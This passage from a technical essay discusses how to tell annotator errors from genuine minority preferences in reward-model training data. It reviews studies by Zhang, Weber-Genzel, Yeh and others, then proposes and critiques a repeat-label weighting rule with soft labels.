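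These results conflict less than they seem to with Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that most disagreement reflects individual taste. Zhang and colleagues compared different people's labels on the same pair and inferred the reasons for disagreement, while Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's scores with that person's other scores. People can differ about how long an answer should be and also change their minds about it from week to week. Neither study measured both kinds of disagreement on the same pairs, so neither can show how much of the disagreement is persistent.

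Research on other kinds of labels raises the same concern about filtering. *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard, 2024) examined labels for sexist online posts. In one dataset, an expert read 100 posts on which annotators disagreed and judged 69% of the disagreements valid, meaning that someone could justify the minority's label. As in Zhang and colleagues' taxonomy, a later reader supplied the reasons, not the annotators.

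A second dataset has 11 categories of sexism. Five subtler ones, such as backhanded compliments, made up 26% of the labels that the fewest annotators chose, but only 11% of majority labels. Pandya and colleagues conclude that the minority often noticed what others missed. But careless clicking could produce a similar pattern, because those five categories would receive 45% of the labels if people chose at random.

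Even a filter that uses true repeats can reduce a minority's share of the annotators. Suppose 20 of 100 annotators belong to a minority group and find the task harder, perhaps because they are working in a second language. If 40% of them fail the consistency check, compared with 20% of everyone else, the group's share falls from 20% to about 16%. A developer could look for this by comparing the choices of annotators who passed with those of annotators who failed. The developer could also give inconsistent annotators less weight instead of removing them. Ghafouri and colleagues describe both approaches but leave open whether either improves a reward model.

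### Asking annotators to check their own reasons

The most direct way to find a label error is to ask whether the annotator stands by the label. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VARIERR NLI*, did this for judgments of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each reason made sense.

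Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error only if everyone who chose it for that item later rejects their own reason. In one item, annotators read that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents and judged whether it followed that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator answered yes, apparently misreading cents as dollars, and later rejected that answer.

| Stage | Labels with reasons | Distinct labels | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) |
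|---|---|---|---|
| Before checking | 1,933 | 878 | 0.35 |
| Author still accepts the reason | 1,712 | 749 | 0.50 |
| At least two of the other three accept it | 1,601 | 642 | 0.69 |

Like kappa, Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement. Self-checking removed 129 of the 878 distinct labels (about 15%), but the items still had 1.5 valid labels on average. Errors and legitimate disagreement were both common, often on the same item.

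Having other annotators check the labels raised agreement further, but it also removed labels that the original annotators still defended. For a minority preference, that would amount to another majority vote. Self-checking isn't fully independent either, because annotators saw everyone else's reasons while reviewing their own labels, and some may have given up a defensible answer after finding that nobody shared it.

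Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether software could find the 129 errors. The scores below are average precision, which is high when a method ranks most of the errors near the top of its list.

| Method | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 |
| Mean confidence during training | 22.8 |
| GPT-4, with access to the reasons | 31.3 |
| Number of annotators who chose the label | 40.8 |
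| Approvals from other annotators | 46.5 |
| Number of annotators, with ties broken by mean confidence | 50.4 |

Mean confidence, a trajectory measure described earlier, was of little use by itself but gave the best result when combined with the number of annotators who chose each label. That number has a built-in advantage, because a label that four people chose counts as an error only if all four reject their reasons. Even so, the result suggests that loss trajectories are more useful for ranking labels chosen by the same number of people than for replacing extra annotators.

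The method would also work for preference pairs. An annotator might write "B answers the question in one line" and later confirm that this was a good reason to prefer B. But the four annotators each spent about 41 hours on the 500 items, or roughly 20 minutes per item between them. A developer could do that for a few hundred pairs but not for a whole training set.

### Reward models that predict disagreement

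A developer who has several labels for some pairs could train a model on them to predict disagreement on the rest. Zhang and colleagues found from score gaps that an ordinary reward model does this poorly, so they trained one that gives each response a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ, making the reward a range of plausible values. They fit these ranges to all the annotators' labels on each pair. A difference of less than 0.5 between two sampled rewards counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and more than 1.5 as a significant one.

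To predict whether people will strongly disagree about responses A and B, the method calculates

|μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B),

where the researchers tuned λ on separate data. A low value means that the average scores are close compared with how much people's opinions vary. The table gives the AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the trajectory experiments, for identifying pairs on which annotators had significant preferences in both directions.

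| Reward model | MultiPref: AUROC | MultiPref: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 66.3% | 0.482 | 68.3% |
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.615 | 66.4% | 0.582 | 68.4% |
| Predicted distribution of 1-to-5 scores | – | – | 0.648 | 65.9% |

The new models improved the AUROC by up to about 0.16, and the one with means and standard deviations lost no accuracy. But an AUROC of 0.615 is low. Strong disagreements make up 11% of MultiPref. If the scores for strong disagreements and for other pairs followed bell curves of equal width, flagging the 11% of pairs rated most likely to be strong disagreements would find only about a fifth of them, and about four in five flagged pairs would be wrong.

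Even a better model would not identify a stable minority, because the spread it predicts also includes careless errors. To predict persistent disagreement, a model would have to be trained on repeated labels or on labels linked to individual annotators.

### Why agreement among reward models is different

Collecting votes from existing reward models is cheaper than collecting them from people. Yeh and colleagues checked the labels in HH-RLHF using eight models with high scores on RewardBench. All eight disagreed with the human label on 7% of pairs, and five to seven disagreed with it on another 19%.

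Many of the unanimously rejected labels do seem to be errors. Yeh and colleagues had three people relabel 40 of these pairs. Where the new majority also opposed the original label, they attributed 64% of the disagreements to mislabelling and the rest to subjective questions, different criteria or two bad responses. They then flipped every label that all eight models rejected, removed the harmlessness pairs on which only one to three models agreed with the label, and trained a language model on the result. GPT-4o judged the new model's answers at least as good as those of a model trained on the original data for 77 of 100 prompts.

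However, eight reward models are not equivalent to eight people, because each model learns to predict the usual choice. If 80% of people prefer A, eight accurate models will all score A higher, while eight randomly chosen people would all pick A only 17% of the time. The committee would therefore unanimously disagree with every label from the other 20%. Reward models may also share mistakes, because developers often train them on similar data, and Yeh and colleagues chose ones that did well on the same benchmark.

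Disagreement among the models is just as hard to interpret. The models may disagree because people do, because the responses are equally bad, or because some models can't judge the topic. Yeh and colleagues also suggest a safer way to use a committee, by sending labels that every model rejects back to the annotator, who decides whether they were mistakes.

### A weighting rule based on repeats

Together, these results suggest a way to limit error-based reweighting to cases where dissenting labels likely express real preferences. The following rule is an untested proposal.

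1. **Collect repeats.** Choose a random calibration subset of pairs from each topic. Have two people judge each pair, and have one of them judge it again a few weeks later with the responses in the opposite order. Each time, the annotator picks a response and then reports whether it was nearly a tie.
2. **Estimate persistent disagreement by topic.** Calculate D_diff and D_same for each topic. Twice the difference is τ.
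3. **Find misranked pairs.** Train a first reward model and test it on pairs that it has not trained on.
4. **Upweight them only where persistent disagreement is high.** In those topics, count each misranked pair twice, for example.
5. **Use soft labels elsewhere.** In the other topics, give misranked pairs no extra weight and train on probabilities instead of certain labels.

The subset has to be random. If a developer repeated only the pairs that a reward model or committee flagged as suspicious, the disagreement rates would not represent the topic. It is also better to calculate τ from the two disagreement rates than from each pair's average. Saravanan and colleagues show that the estimate from averages is too low by (1 − μ²) / n, where μ is the pair's average preference and n is its number of anonymous labels. With two labels per pair and 30% disagreement, the error would be 0.30, more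 than the true τ of 0.20 in the example above.

The two-group model from that example suggests what should count as "high". Most dissenting labels come from people who hold the minority preference if the minority is larger than the slip rate, which is the case when

D_same < (1 − √(1 − 2D_diff)) / 2.

The right-hand side is the share of labels that go to the less popular response, which is 18% when D_diff is 30%. The dataset with a D_same of 10% clearly qualifies for upweighting. The one with 20% is slightly above the limit, and the one with 28% is well above it.

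The weight should stay small. In the dataset with a D_same of 10%, only 15% of annotators prefer B, but if the model misranks all the labels for B, any weight above about 4.4 would make B score higher than A. A weight of 2 reduces A's score lead from 1.49 to 0.80.

For the soft labels, let d be the score gap in favour of the response the annotator chose, and let q be the probability that the annotator would have chosen it without a slip. The loss becomes

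−q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d).

With a slip rate of 11%, q is 0.89, and training stops widening the gap on a single pair at about 2.06. This limits how strongly the model can memorise a wrong label. Over many similar pairs, the gap in favour of A shrinks from 1.49 to 1.07, but the order of the responses never reverses. q can be 0.5 for near-ties, and for pairs with several labels it can be the share of annotators who chose that response.

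Soft labels also keep contested pairs in the training data, which may be worthwhile. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 summary comparisons. The model trained on pairs with a wide range of agreement was the most accurate, ahead of the one trained only on high-agreement pairs. The one trained only on low-agreement pairs was the least accurate. All four used ordinary labels, so the experiment supports keeping a mixture of pairs but doesn't test soft labels.

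### Where the rule could fail

The most immediate problem is that the estimates are imprecise. Collecting a second annotator's label and a repeat label for 200 calibration pairs in each of ten topics would add 4,000 labels, which would cost $2,000 at 50 cents each. The margin of error would still be about 4 points for a D_same of 10% and 6 points for a D_diff of 30%, and wider if a few annotators supplied most of the labels. This precision is barely enough to justify upweighting even in the clearest of the three datasets above. If a developer used more topics to find smaller groups, each estimate would be less precise.

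The rule also can't help a minority that is smaller than the slip rate. If 3% of annotators firmly hold the minority preference and everyone else slips 10% of the time, most of the dissenting labels are errors and the topic won't qualify. Nor can the rule help a minority spread thinly over many topics. Using annotator identifiers to link each person's labels across topics might reveal such a group, but the rule uses only topic averages.

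Even in a topic that qualifies, some of the extra weight goes to errors. In the dataset with a D_same of 10%, a quarter of the labels for B are slips. Persistent disagreement can also reflect a lasting misunderstanding. Before upweighting a topic, a developer could ask annotators for written reasons on a small sample of misranked pairs and have them check those reasons later, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did.

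Finally, one reward score can't satisfy two groups that want opposite things, so a developer who can identify users' preferences when the model is in use should personalise the model instead. Otherwise, the weight in step 4 determines how far the model moves from the majority's preference towards the minority's, and the developer can't use repeat labels to decide how far it should move.
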